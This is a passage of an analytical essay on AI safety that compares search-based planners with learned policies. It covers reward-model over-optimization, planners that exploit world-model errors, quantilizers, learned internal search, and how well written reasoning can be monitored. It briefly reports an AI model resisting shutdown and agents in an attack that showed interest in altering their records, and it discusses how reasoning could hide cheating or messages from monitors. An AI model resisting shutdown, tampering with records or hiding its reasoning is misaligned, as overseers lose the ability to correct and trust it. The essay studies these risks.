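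| Plans compared | Bell-curve error: proxy score | Bell-curve error: true value | Rare huge errors: chance of meeting one | Rare huge errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

With 100 plans to choose from, the proxy with rare huge errors works better than the other, so a designer who tested both at that strength would choose it. But with 10,000 plans, it is no better than picking one at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

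Real errors can lead to worse results than this, because they often depend on the truth. If a world model doesn't register a person lying in the aisle, the route over that person gets a good score because the score omits the harm that makes the route terrible.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as people would. The scores were mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But they doubt that the errors are independent of the answers' true quality, and they think future reward models could have heavier tails. They also note that their result doesn't hold if the reward has an upper limit. A reward for being close to a target has such a limit, because the distance can't fall below zero. But the predicted distance can be wrong, so a plan predicted to reach the target can still end up any distance from it.

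### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the primitive form of search that LeCun concedes some language models perform. The model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The reward model serves the same purpose as a planner's cost function.

Researchers usually measure the strength of this search by how far the selected answers differ, as a distribution, from the model's ordinary ones. The measure is called KL divergence, and for best-of-n it equals

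ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats, a unit of information. It is 0 at n = 1 and 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6, at n = 100. Doubling a large n adds about 0.7 nats, so even 60,000 answers give only 10 nats.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used this measure to draw the first careful curve of over-optimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, selected answers with those, and checked the gold score of the winners. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

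R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at n = 100, the whole gain would be gone at about 5 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

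Bell-curve noise alone cannot make the true score fall, so some other Goodhart effect must have contributed. Larger reward models gave better results. At the same strength of search, a larger, more capable answering model did not over-optimize the flawed score any more than a smaller one, which is a small point against Bengio. However, all the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments produced no equally clear law for the amount of preference data.

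Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good alternative. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

shortfall ≤ C/n + ε√n.

C is large when the model rarely writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.03 at n = 10, 0.20 at n = 100 and 1.00 at n = 10,000. Sampling more answers raises the chance that one is good, but also the chance that the reward model badly overrates one. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases the shortfall itself grows with √n.

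Their remedy is to pick at random among the answers that score above a cutoff, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so generating more answers does not weaken the guarantee. They tried both methods with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on school maths problems. The figures are changes in accuracy compared with a single answer.

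| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion weights | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

The same search made results worse with the weakest reward model and much better with the strongest. Caution hardly reduced performance where the reward model was good, and the small losses in the last two rows are within the margin of error.

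Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and is worth 0 otherwise. Best-of-n is then worth

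0.6ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 0.101 at n = 1, 0.112 at n = 2, 0.015 at n = 10 and 0.632 at n = 1,000. One peak may well be the usual pattern, but a designer who has found a peak can't be sure that the curve never turns again.

Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of answers with known true rewards to find the point where true reward peaks. They then either stop optimizing there or use soft selection, which picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores. In one test, the proxy was inaccurate only for the 5% of answers it scored highest, and soft selection still beat best-of-n by 10% once there were about 50 or more answers to choose from.

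In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do without true rewards by training a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract those errors from the score as a penalty. On the school maths problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at n = 512. The penalty needs a suitable weight, since a light one left the final accuracy at 72.5%.

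On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied and difficult reasoning problems, accuracy without the penalty fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty raised the final accuracy to 11.0%. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 22.1%, so it may be best not to use a score this misleading.

### Plans that work only in the model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, looked for the same pattern in planners of LeCun's type, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. The usual sampling planner draws 300 action sequences in each round, keeps the best 30 and runs for 30 rounds. After each round, Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in a simulator without giving the planner new observations along the way.

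In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to get through a door into the next room. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

| Task and planner | Success at the best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds | Solved earlier, lost by round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 28% | 52% |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 68% | 64% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 80% | 77% | 75% | 7% |

Over the 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200. In one Wall problem, the final plan reached the goal in the model's prediction but ended on the wrong side of the wall in the simulator. At round 10 on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also a difference in true cost. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the search was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

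The damage varies a lot between planners. Of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. The world model learned from both, scored normally on the usual check of prediction error, and underestimated how far an action would carry the agent. The search found actions that exploited this error. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%, which fits LeCun's picture of engineers finding and repairing faults. But the researchers found this fault only because they could run the bad plans and see them fail.

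Replanning also helps. When the planner on Wall stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan from where the agent had ended up, it succeeded 88% of the time. This works when the agent can recover from a bad plan, which may not be possible after a collision.

### When planners need more search

Weak searches fail for the simpler reason that they never find a good plan. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a search over 320 action sequences with one over 9,000, using DINO-WM and a related planner, JEPA-WM. The larger search raised JEPA-WM's success rate from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into place, and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall.

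This doesn't contradict the results of Tian and colleagues, because Zhang and Li compared a very small search with a normal one, while the decline on Wall began about a third of the way through a normal search and continued beyond it. Zhang and Li also used a different trained copy of DINO-WM. But their results also show the scores becoming less informative late in a search. On a maze task, the top-scored plan among the finalists succeeded 75.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a randomly chosen finalist.

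Zhang and Li also tested whether the errors came from the world model or the cost function. They executed the final candidates of the small search and applied the same distance measure to the real end states instead of the predicted ones. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 is a random one, JEPA-WM's error on the maze dropped from 0.61 to 0.06, so the predictions had caused most of it. On Push-T, the error dropped only from 0.58 to 0.53. Most of that error came from the cost function, because distance in the model's compressed description is a poor measure of how close the block is to its target.

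A poor cost function matters more when goals are distant. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) starts from a copy of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away, and attributes the drop to the planning objective. The least accurate of three trained copies was the best at long range. A learned critic, which LeCun proposes for this purpose, can help a lot. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that simulated 9,000 action sequences reached 20% of the distant goals with plain distance and 68% with a critic.

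Looking further ahead also helped in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). A planner that never observed the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted 5 steps ahead and in 36% at 30 steps, which took six times the computation. With a new observation after every step, the success rates were 30% and 52%. *IMWM* (2026) reports that planners with exact dynamics and a limited budget still failed because they did not find the right actions, so even a perfect world model would need a good search.

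LeCun can therefore point to real gains from search in his kind of system. Stronger search improves results while the search is still too weak to find good plans, or when designers improve the cost function along with the search. It starts to make results worse once the remaining candidate plans differ mainly in how wrong the model is about them.

### Limits on search and what they cost

One remedy is to penalize plans the planner is unsure about. Suppose five separately trained world models predict 3, 3, 3, 3 and 10 minutes for a shortcut, and all predict 5 for the familiar route. The shortcut's average is 4.4, so an ordinary planner takes it. A worst-case planner uses the 10-minute prediction and takes the familiar route. A milder rule penalizes disagreement by adding k times the standard deviation (2.8 minutes for the shortcut) to the average, and avoids the shortcut once k exceeds about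 0.21. If the four optimistic models are right, avoiding the shortcut adds about 2 minutes to every trip.

Disagreement among models also doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. When Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors on Wall, success rose from 39% to only 61%. The predictors had presumably all learned from the same faulty positions.

Their own remedy did better. A small extra network estimates the total movement needed to get from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. Success rose to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, while planning time increased by at most 3.1%. But on planners that had no serious problem, the remedy brought no significant gain, and results were sometimes worse with it. DINO-WM's success on a maze fell from 100% to 92%, and JEPA-WM's on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%.

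Designers can also keep the planner near familiar actions by limiting each action to the range in the training data. This limit raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on TwoRoom from 77% to 70%. It hardly changed the failures on Cube, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences the model mispredicted.

Limiting how much a system differs on average from ordinary behaviour can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a system can stay arbitrarily close to ordinary behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, and still get an enormous average score without achieving any more than before. It does this by very occasionally choosing an action whose score is far too high.

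A quantilizer limits how strongly the search can favour any one plan. Designers choose a baseline, which is a source of ordinary plans such as the routes human drivers take, and a fraction q. The system ranks the baseline's plans by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. No plan is then more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. So for any kind of harm, including one that nobody has thought of,

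expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline.

In the earlier example with rare huge errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 10% chance of picking a plan with such an error, however many plans it ranks. The true value of its choice averages about 2.43, compared with 2.27 for the best of 100 plans and 0 for the best of 10,000. A similar bound applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, so the bound weakens as n grows.

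The guarantee limits harm only relative to the baseline. If one ordinary trip in 10,000 injures somebody, the bound at q = 0.01 allows injuries in one trip in 100. If the system picks six actions one at a time this way, instead of picking a whole plan, a q of 0.1 allows a millionfold increase in risk. And if the baseline never produces a plan that solves the task, neither will the quantilizer. In LeCun's design, the learned policy could supply the baseline, but designers would then have to trust the policy. Sampling planners start from random actions, which are not a safe baseline for a robot among people.

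Better training can reduce the errors themselves. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, point out in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) that a world model trains to predict the next state, while a planner uses it to find actions. They add synthesized data to the training so that the model is more reliable during search. Planning with gradients, the method LeCun prefers, had performed worse than sampling, but with this training it matched or beat sampling while taking 10% of the time. The approach requires extra training, and the model may still be wrong about plans unlike the synthesized ones.

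### Can the designer tell in time?

Stronger optimization can give worse results for a whole planner. To check for this, Tian and colleagues suggest running the planner on about 50 problems, executing its plan after every round of search, and counting the problems it solves in one round but fails in a later one. In the ten cases where they had a separate set of problems for this check, it sorted the planners into the same two groups as the full test. Designers can then stop the search earlier, add a check or look for faults in the data. The method requires a simulator, or a setting where failures do little harm and are quick to see.

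Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a single plan will fail. Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from successful ones by predicted cost, by resemblance to the training data and by how unusual the actions were. No score did better than 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where over-optimization begins for a particular question.

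A test at one strength of search is also weak evidence about a much stronger search. If errors affect one plan in 1,000, a search over 100 plans will include none of the affected plans about 90% of the time. Bengio's worry is strongest here, because a more capable planner would run searches that nobody had tested, possibly on tasks where the true outcome appears only years later.

These experiments measured missed targets, not injuries, and the planners had no guardrails. But the same selection would undermine a learned harm check or a guardrail that relies on a learned model's risk estimates. Suppose a robot has a hard limit on collision risk, and every fast route exceeds it. The world model correctly rates 99% of fast routes as over the limit and wrongly rates the rest as under it. If the errors are independent, a search over 10 fast routes has about a 10% chance of including a misrated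 one, and a search over 300 has about a 95% chance. The planner then takes that route because it is faster than any safe one. An engineer who checked the risk estimates on randomly chosen fast routes would have found them about 99% accurate.

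## Is open search easier to inspect than learned behaviour?

An engineer can test the planner from the outside by checking its risk estimates on randomly chosen routes, but she can also look inside it. If the planner is programmed to save every candidate plan with its predicted states and score, she can see which plans lost and by how much, then change a term in the cost function and run the same decision again. A learned policy gives her much less to inspect, because whatever objective it picked up in training is spread across its weights, and no single number represents avoiding people.

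LeCun mostly promises control, and the argument that his design would be easier to inspect comes from others who have studied it. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* predicts that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would become much easier because the agent plans explicitly. One commenter objected that the agent would still be "a big old pile of vectors" with a cost function attached. The post's author replied that every action would at least have a clear cause, since the planner would choose it because it predicted a low-cost state. The author added that decoding that state might be hard, but would be much easier than finding a policy's aims in its internal activity.

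### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge gives the clearest account of the underlying contrast in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem on the spot. An amortized optimizer learns from a dataset of problems and solutions, and then maps any new problem straight to an answer. Millidge states this in the language of Bayesian statistics, and a reader suggested a simpler version. For the warehouse robot, it looks roughly like this:

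Direct: a*(s) = arg min over a of J(s, a)

Amortized: φ* = arg min over φ of the average, over training situations s, of D(a*(s), A(s; φ))

Here s is the situation, a is a plan and J is its total cost. A is a network with weights φ, and D measures how far its answer is from the correct one. The direct optimizer evaluates J every time the robot chooses a plan. The amortized one needs J only for producing the training examples. After that, the robot computes A(s; φ*) without evaluating J.

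Amortizing is attractive because it is fast. According to *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, a network that has learned from many similar problems can use what they have in common to solve the next one "many orders of magnitudes" faster than a method that starts from scratch.

Millidge distinguishes direct from amortized optimizers by imagining each with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best possible solution, while an amortized one would perfectly reproduce the pattern of solutions in its data, including their flaws. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power to play arbitrarily well, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games. Most strong systems mix the two. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, searches over moves but relies on trained networks to suggest promising ones and to estimate how good a position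 is. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortized mixture too, though he says he is highly uncertain.

Millidge's view on safety is nearly the opposite of LeCun's. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour, so its safety depends on its objective. An amortized system tends to stay near the solutions in its data, which developers can select, and Millidge thinks such systems are probably much safer overall. His argument is about predictability, which differs from readability. An engineer may know every term in a planner's objective and still be surprised when the robot speeds at people to make them jump aside, and she may forecast a learned policy's usual behaviour quite well from its record without knowing any reason for it.

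Readers doubted that amortized systems would stay so predictable. One pointed out that developers with huge computing power would use it to generate more data, which would eventually include the unwanted solutions too. Removing them might then be as hard as keeping a search away from them. Another asked how anyone could predict errors in unfamiliar situations from performance in familiar ones, since nobody can list all the ways a situation might be unfamiliar.

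### Reading one decision

Suppose the robot's collision penalty has a weight of 200, which earlier was enough to send it around the outer route, and it takes the direct aisle anyway. The saved record might look like this:

| Plan | Travel time | Collision penalty | Critic's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct aisle | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Outer route | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

The engineer can see that the robot's choice depended on the critic, the learned module that forecasts later costs. Without it, the totals would have been 8 and 6, and the robot would have driven around. She can also calculate that any collision weight above 300 would have changed the choice. To learn as much about a policy, she would have to test it in many altered situations.

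She can't see why the critic's forecast for the outer route is 5. The critic may have learned that the longer drive drains the battery, or it may have overgeneralized from one bad afternoon. Because it is a trained network, she has to test it from the outside, for example by varying the battery level and seeing how the forecast changes. She can also inspect only part of the collision penalty. Its code is readable, but the code multiplies a 0.02 chance of collision that came from the world model.

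The weights may also have changed since the last decision, because LeCun's configurator sets them. In his 2022 paper, LeCun warns that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He suggests allowing only simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost and more freedom with the critic. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals. The record might therefore show that the robot switched to a new subgoal at 10:15 without showing what made the configurator choose it.

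Rejected plans are the easiest part to save but probably the hardest to review. A sampling planner that scores 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds produces 9,000 of them for a single decision. LeCun notes that if the world model also allows k outcomes at each step, the number of possible futures grows as kᵗ over t steps. With three outcomes and ten steps, one plan already has 59,049 possible futures. The engineer would need software to pick out the few worth reading. A planner that uses gradients, as LeCun prefers, produces earlier versions of its final plan rather than separate alternatives. Neither kind of record will include a safer plan that the planner never generated.

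### Decoding the predicted states

The predicted states would be the most useful thing to read, since they hold what the planner expects to happen, but they are long lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. In his 2022 slides, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun calls for reasoning with "no symbols, no logic", only vectors and continuous functions. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that search should take place in an abstract continuous space rather than in language. He has good reasons, because such a space can drop details that nobody could predict, but it gives an overseer no words to read.

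The engineer could recover some meaning with a probe, a small network trained to estimate a particular quantity from another network's internal numbers. She could label a few thousand recorded scenes with the distance to the nearest person, train a probe to estimate that distance from the state vector, and then apply it to the states the planner predicts. Tian and colleagues added a similar network to their planners, and its success suggests that at least some physical information in these vectors is recoverable and useful.

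A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. One that works on real scenes may also fail on predicted ones, especially the unusual ones that an intensive search tends to reach. The rest of the record may not help much either, since Tian and colleagues could see all of their planners' costs and plans but still could not reliably tell which plans would fail.

In his 2022 paper, LeCun proposes keeping the state of the world in a memory with a separate entry for each thing in it, which might make states easier to read. If somebody carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the agent updates only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms. The engineer would then at least know which vector to decode to check on a particular person in the aisle.

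All this assumes that the module labelled "world model" only predicts. *Safety Implications* raises the possibility that if developers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator could begin to learn a policy of its own, and its label would no longer describe what it does. The labels are more reliable when developers train the modules separately. LeWorldModel, for instance, learns from recordings that contain no scores, which does not directly train it to favour one outcome over another.

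### When plans turn into habits

LeCun intends his agent to plan only some tasks. A policy trained on the planner's choices would take over the tasks that come up often, which his slides call "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". A compiler turns code that people can read into machine code that runs fast but that hardly anyone can read. Similarly, the trained policy would be faster than the planner but harder to inspect.

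The 2022 paper specifies that when the compiled policy acts alone, it uses neither the world model nor the cost. The cost module still scores the current state and stores the result for later training, but the score does not affect the action. A guardrail that could have ruled out the aisle can therefore only record a collision after the robot has hit somebody.

The policy can learn caution only from the planner's examples, and it learns guardrails least well when they rarely change the planner's choices. If the collision penalty changes the best route in only 1 of every 1,000 training situations, a policy that ignored the penalty would still agree with the planner 99.9% of the time, and its average training error would be barely higher than if it had learned the penalty.

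LeCun's Harvard slides contain a formula, aimed at language models, that applies here as well. If each piece of text has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 0.001, a policy would match the planner's choices throughout a 100-step delivery about 90% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. This makes the estimate too pessimistic for language models, which can revise an earlier step, and for robots, which can steer back after drifting off course, though a collision is harder to undo.

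Ease of inspection also depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from learned policies rather than planning. LeCun allows for several policies working at once, each specialized for its own tasks. An engineer reading a robot's planning record might find careful planning of the afternoon's deliveries but nothing about how the robot is steering past people at that moment.

Designers could fix part of this with components already in LeCun's design. While the policy is acting, the agent can run the world model one step ahead, but only to compare the prediction with what happens and correct the model. Designers could run that step before the action, apply the guardrails to the predicted state, and switch to the planner if that state violates them. This needs one prediction instead of thousands. It would stop a robot that was about to hit someone, but not one turning into an aisle that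 will be full of people in three minutes. Using the policy only to give the planner a first guess would keep the guardrails in every decision but lose much of the policy's speed.

A compiled policy has one advantage over policies trained in other ways, which is that engineers can compare it with the original planner in millions of simulated situations without paying anyone to label the right answers. They could pick the situations where a guardrail changes the planner's choice and check whether the policy's choice reflects the guardrail too.

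### Search that nobody wrote

Some policies seem to contain a search, or something close to it, although no programmer put it there. The contrast so far has assumed that they contain none.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a trained network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network alone, which proposes a move in a single pass. Stuart Russell, LeCun's opponent in the 2019 thread, is a co-author. The researchers selected tactical puzzles that the network solved, that have one best line of play, and that are hard to judge without looking ahead.

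They began with activation patching, in which researchers overwrite some of a network's internal numbers and measure how much its output changes. Overwriting the numbers for squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect. They also found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, linked the squares of later moves with those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The probe alone would show only that the information is present, but the patching indicates that the network uses it.

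The result covers positions chosen because they favour look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues call it an existence proof. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and handles more than one possible line of play, but this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead breaks down there or works normally and is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors, roughly the network's habits, override look-ahead. An inspector could therefore correctly identify a search inside a network and still be wrong about what determines its moves.

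Similar evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and reward and had no explicit world model. Earlier researchers had noticed agents of this type behaving as if they plan, but behaviour alone can't show whether they do. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for concepts useful for planning in the network's internal activity, then tested whether the agent relied on them. They found that it formed plans to push particular boxes to particular targets. They could also steer the agent by altering those plans, which is stronger evidence that it uses them than a probe's accuracy.

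These studies narrow the gap between planners and policies in two ways. If researchers can find and edit a plan inside a trained policy, then the policy is less opaque than LeCun's contrast implies, at least in a board game with known rules and a short list of likely concepts. But a policy that searches internally may also have a planner's flexibility without any written cost function or guardrail.

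The second possibility is the worry that Hubinger and colleagues made prominent in 2019 with their work on learned optimizers. They call a trained model itself an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective represented inside it. That objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on without their knowing. The chess and Sokoban studies are evidence of internal plans. It would take considerably more evidence to show that a network also has an internal objective and that this objective is the wrong one.

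Millidge thought powerful searches were unlikely to form within a single pass, because current networks run a fixed number of steps and cannot branch the way a tree search does. He added that larger or better networks might change this. Some readers thought he was overconfident about what a search requires. Another argued instead that a network can learn so many good rules of thumb that it looks goal-directed without doing any search.

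A learned search could plausibly appear in LeCun's compiled policies, because they have to reproduce answers that came from a search, and one way to do that is to search. The policy would then need an internal stand-in for the cost, and nobody would have made that stand-in immutable. It might well omit a collision penalty that mattered in only 1 of 1,000 examples.

Readers of *Safety Implications* disagreed about whether training would produce other optimizers in the rest of LeCun's agent. One argued that this is unlikely because the system as a whole already optimizes. Another answered that each module has its own task and might perform it best by optimizing. A third was moderately optimistic that engineers could tailor a world model so narrowly to prediction that it would remain only a world model.

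### Reasoning in words

Today's language models fall between a planner and a policy that acts without showing intermediate steps. Each pass through the network is opaque, but the model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back on later passes. Millidge regards this as a very basic form of direct optimization. An overseer can read these steps without a probe because they are in ordinary language, unlike the state vectors in LeCun's design.

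Most of the evidence on why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, and on what the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew, came from their written reasoning. A record of actions alone would not have answered either question. The agents in the attack wrote down their reasoning before or while they acted, so a monitor reading it at the time might have raised the alarm, though in July nobody acted on it in time.

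But a model's answer doesn't have to follow from what it has written. Millidge points out that a model could in principle hide information for its later passes in the wording of innocent-looking text, though he thinks this would be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction. Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it, since either would lower the penalty. Some of the agents in the July attack had already shown an interest in altering their records.

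In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder for overseers to monitor. One model doesn't establish a trend, but nobody designed written reasoning as a safety feature, so developers who rely on it have to check that it still works with each new model. A planner's written cost function is more dependable in this respect, because the search cannot run without it.

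Bengio's Explainer is meant to make answers depend on stated reasons in a similar way. In the earlier example, the 31% chance of a late parcel came from three estimates: a 30% chance that the goods lift was broken, an 80% chance of a delay if it was, and a 10% chance of a delay if it was working. The answer therefore has to depend on the hypothesis about the lift. If a porter reports that the lift is working, the answer must fall to 10%. If the chance of a broken lift rises to 60%, the answer becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%.

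An irrelevant explanation would also be easy to spot. If the Predictor put the chance of a late parcel at 31% whether or not the lift worked, anyone could see that the lift had nothing to do with the answer. A language model can write three paragraphs about the lift without showing whether they affected its conclusion.

The three probabilities still come from a trained network, and the arithmetic doesn't show why the Predictor chose 80% rather than 50%. Working through many hypotheses also takes time, so operators would be tempted to answer routine questions with the Predictor's single amortized pass, which is faster but produces no hypotheses to read. A network trained only to predict might also contain a search of its own.

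## Is probabilistic prediction itself the pursuit of a goal?

Even a predictor with no hidden search is trained to minimize the gap between its answers and the posterior. A critic could say that this gives it a goal. Bengio needs to show that the critic is wrong, or that such a goal is harmless, because his design relies on one component that has no preference about what happens.

### Inference as optimization, and planning as inference

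The critic can start from the mathematics. Given data D, the posterior over hypotheses h is the distribution q that minimizes

the average over q of { −log P(D | h) } + KL(q, prior).

The first term is small when q favours hypotheses that explain the data well. The second is the KL divergence, which penalizes moving away from the prior. For the warehouse camera, the prior chance of a blocked aisle was 20%, and an alert raised it to about 69%. The quantity above is 1.86 if the estimate stays at 20%, 1.35 at 69% and 1.56 at 95%. Bayes' rule gives the estimate with the lowest value, just as a planner picks the route with the lowest cost.

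The translation also works the other way, as Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains. He adds a yes-or-no variable for success to a model of states and actions, and makes success less probable as the cost rises. Where each action has one predictable result, asking which plan the agent followed, given that it succeeded, yields

P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × exp(−cost of the plan).

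If the robot's 4-minute and 6-minute routes are equally likely beforehand, the shorter one gets a probability of 88%. If the robot normally takes the longer route nine times in ten, the shorter one gets only 45%. Multiplying both costs by 5 raises the 45% to more than 99.9%, and as the multiplier grows, the result approaches ordinary planning.

The match is less exact when luck is involved. Suppose a shortcut takes 1 minute half the time and 20 minutes otherwise, an average of 10.5. Conditioning on success treats the shortcut as if it took about 1.7 minutes, because success is good evidence that the robot was lucky. The shortcut therefore beats a route that always takes 4 minutes. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and corrects it with an approximate form of inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents another modification,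 called K-learning.

This difference matters for the critic's case because a predictor infers both what the agent did and how lucky it was, while a planner can choose only what to do. Levine also had to add the success variable and its link to the cost, so his result shows that people can give an inference engine a goal, not that every inference engine has one.

### A chess rater that becomes a player

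A more practical objection is that the Predictor could become part of an agent depending on how it is used, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their July 2026 paper. In the same way, a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player, without any change to its weights, if somebody always plays the move it rates highest.

The rater and a trained player still differ in how they respond when people use their outputs differently. Suppose somebody starts playing the lowest-rated move. The rater would keep giving the same ratings and lose, while a player that kept training on wins would learn to give its best moves the lowest ratings. An agent is hard to control because its outputs can adapt to whatever people do in response. An honest rater's outputs don't adapt this way because they depend on the facts about each move. An honest rater can still be dangerous to anyone who asks it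 for a powerful plan and carries the plan out.

Philosophers call a similar contrast a difference in direction of fit. If a warehouse's stock list doesn't match its shelves, the clerk corrects the list, but if an order doesn't match the shelves, she changes the shelves. Inference treats the data as fixed, like the shelves in the first case, and the answers have to match it. But if answers can influence the data that will later score them, a predictor can also lower its error by changing the world.

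### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal test. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when that helps to predict its behaviour. Their score compares two predictions, one that assumes the system pursues a utility function U (in effect, a reward) and one that assumes it acts at random. For a single decision, it is

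the highest value, over all β, of the average of { log π(action) − log(1/number of actions) },

where π(action) ∝ exp(β × expected U).

This is the exponential formula from planning as inference, with β as a measure of how competently the system pursues U.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, equally often. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and goes to the correct side 80% of the time. U is 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The best-fitting β predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

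The same measure can be applied to a weather forecaster. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally common, the evidence is clear, and the forecaster is still right only 80% of the time. The score is again 0.19 if the utility is being right, but it is 0 if the utility is rain, because a system cannot be goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. By this measure, the critic is correct that a good predictor pursues accuracy, but that goal is harmless if the forecaster cannot become more accurate by changing the weather.

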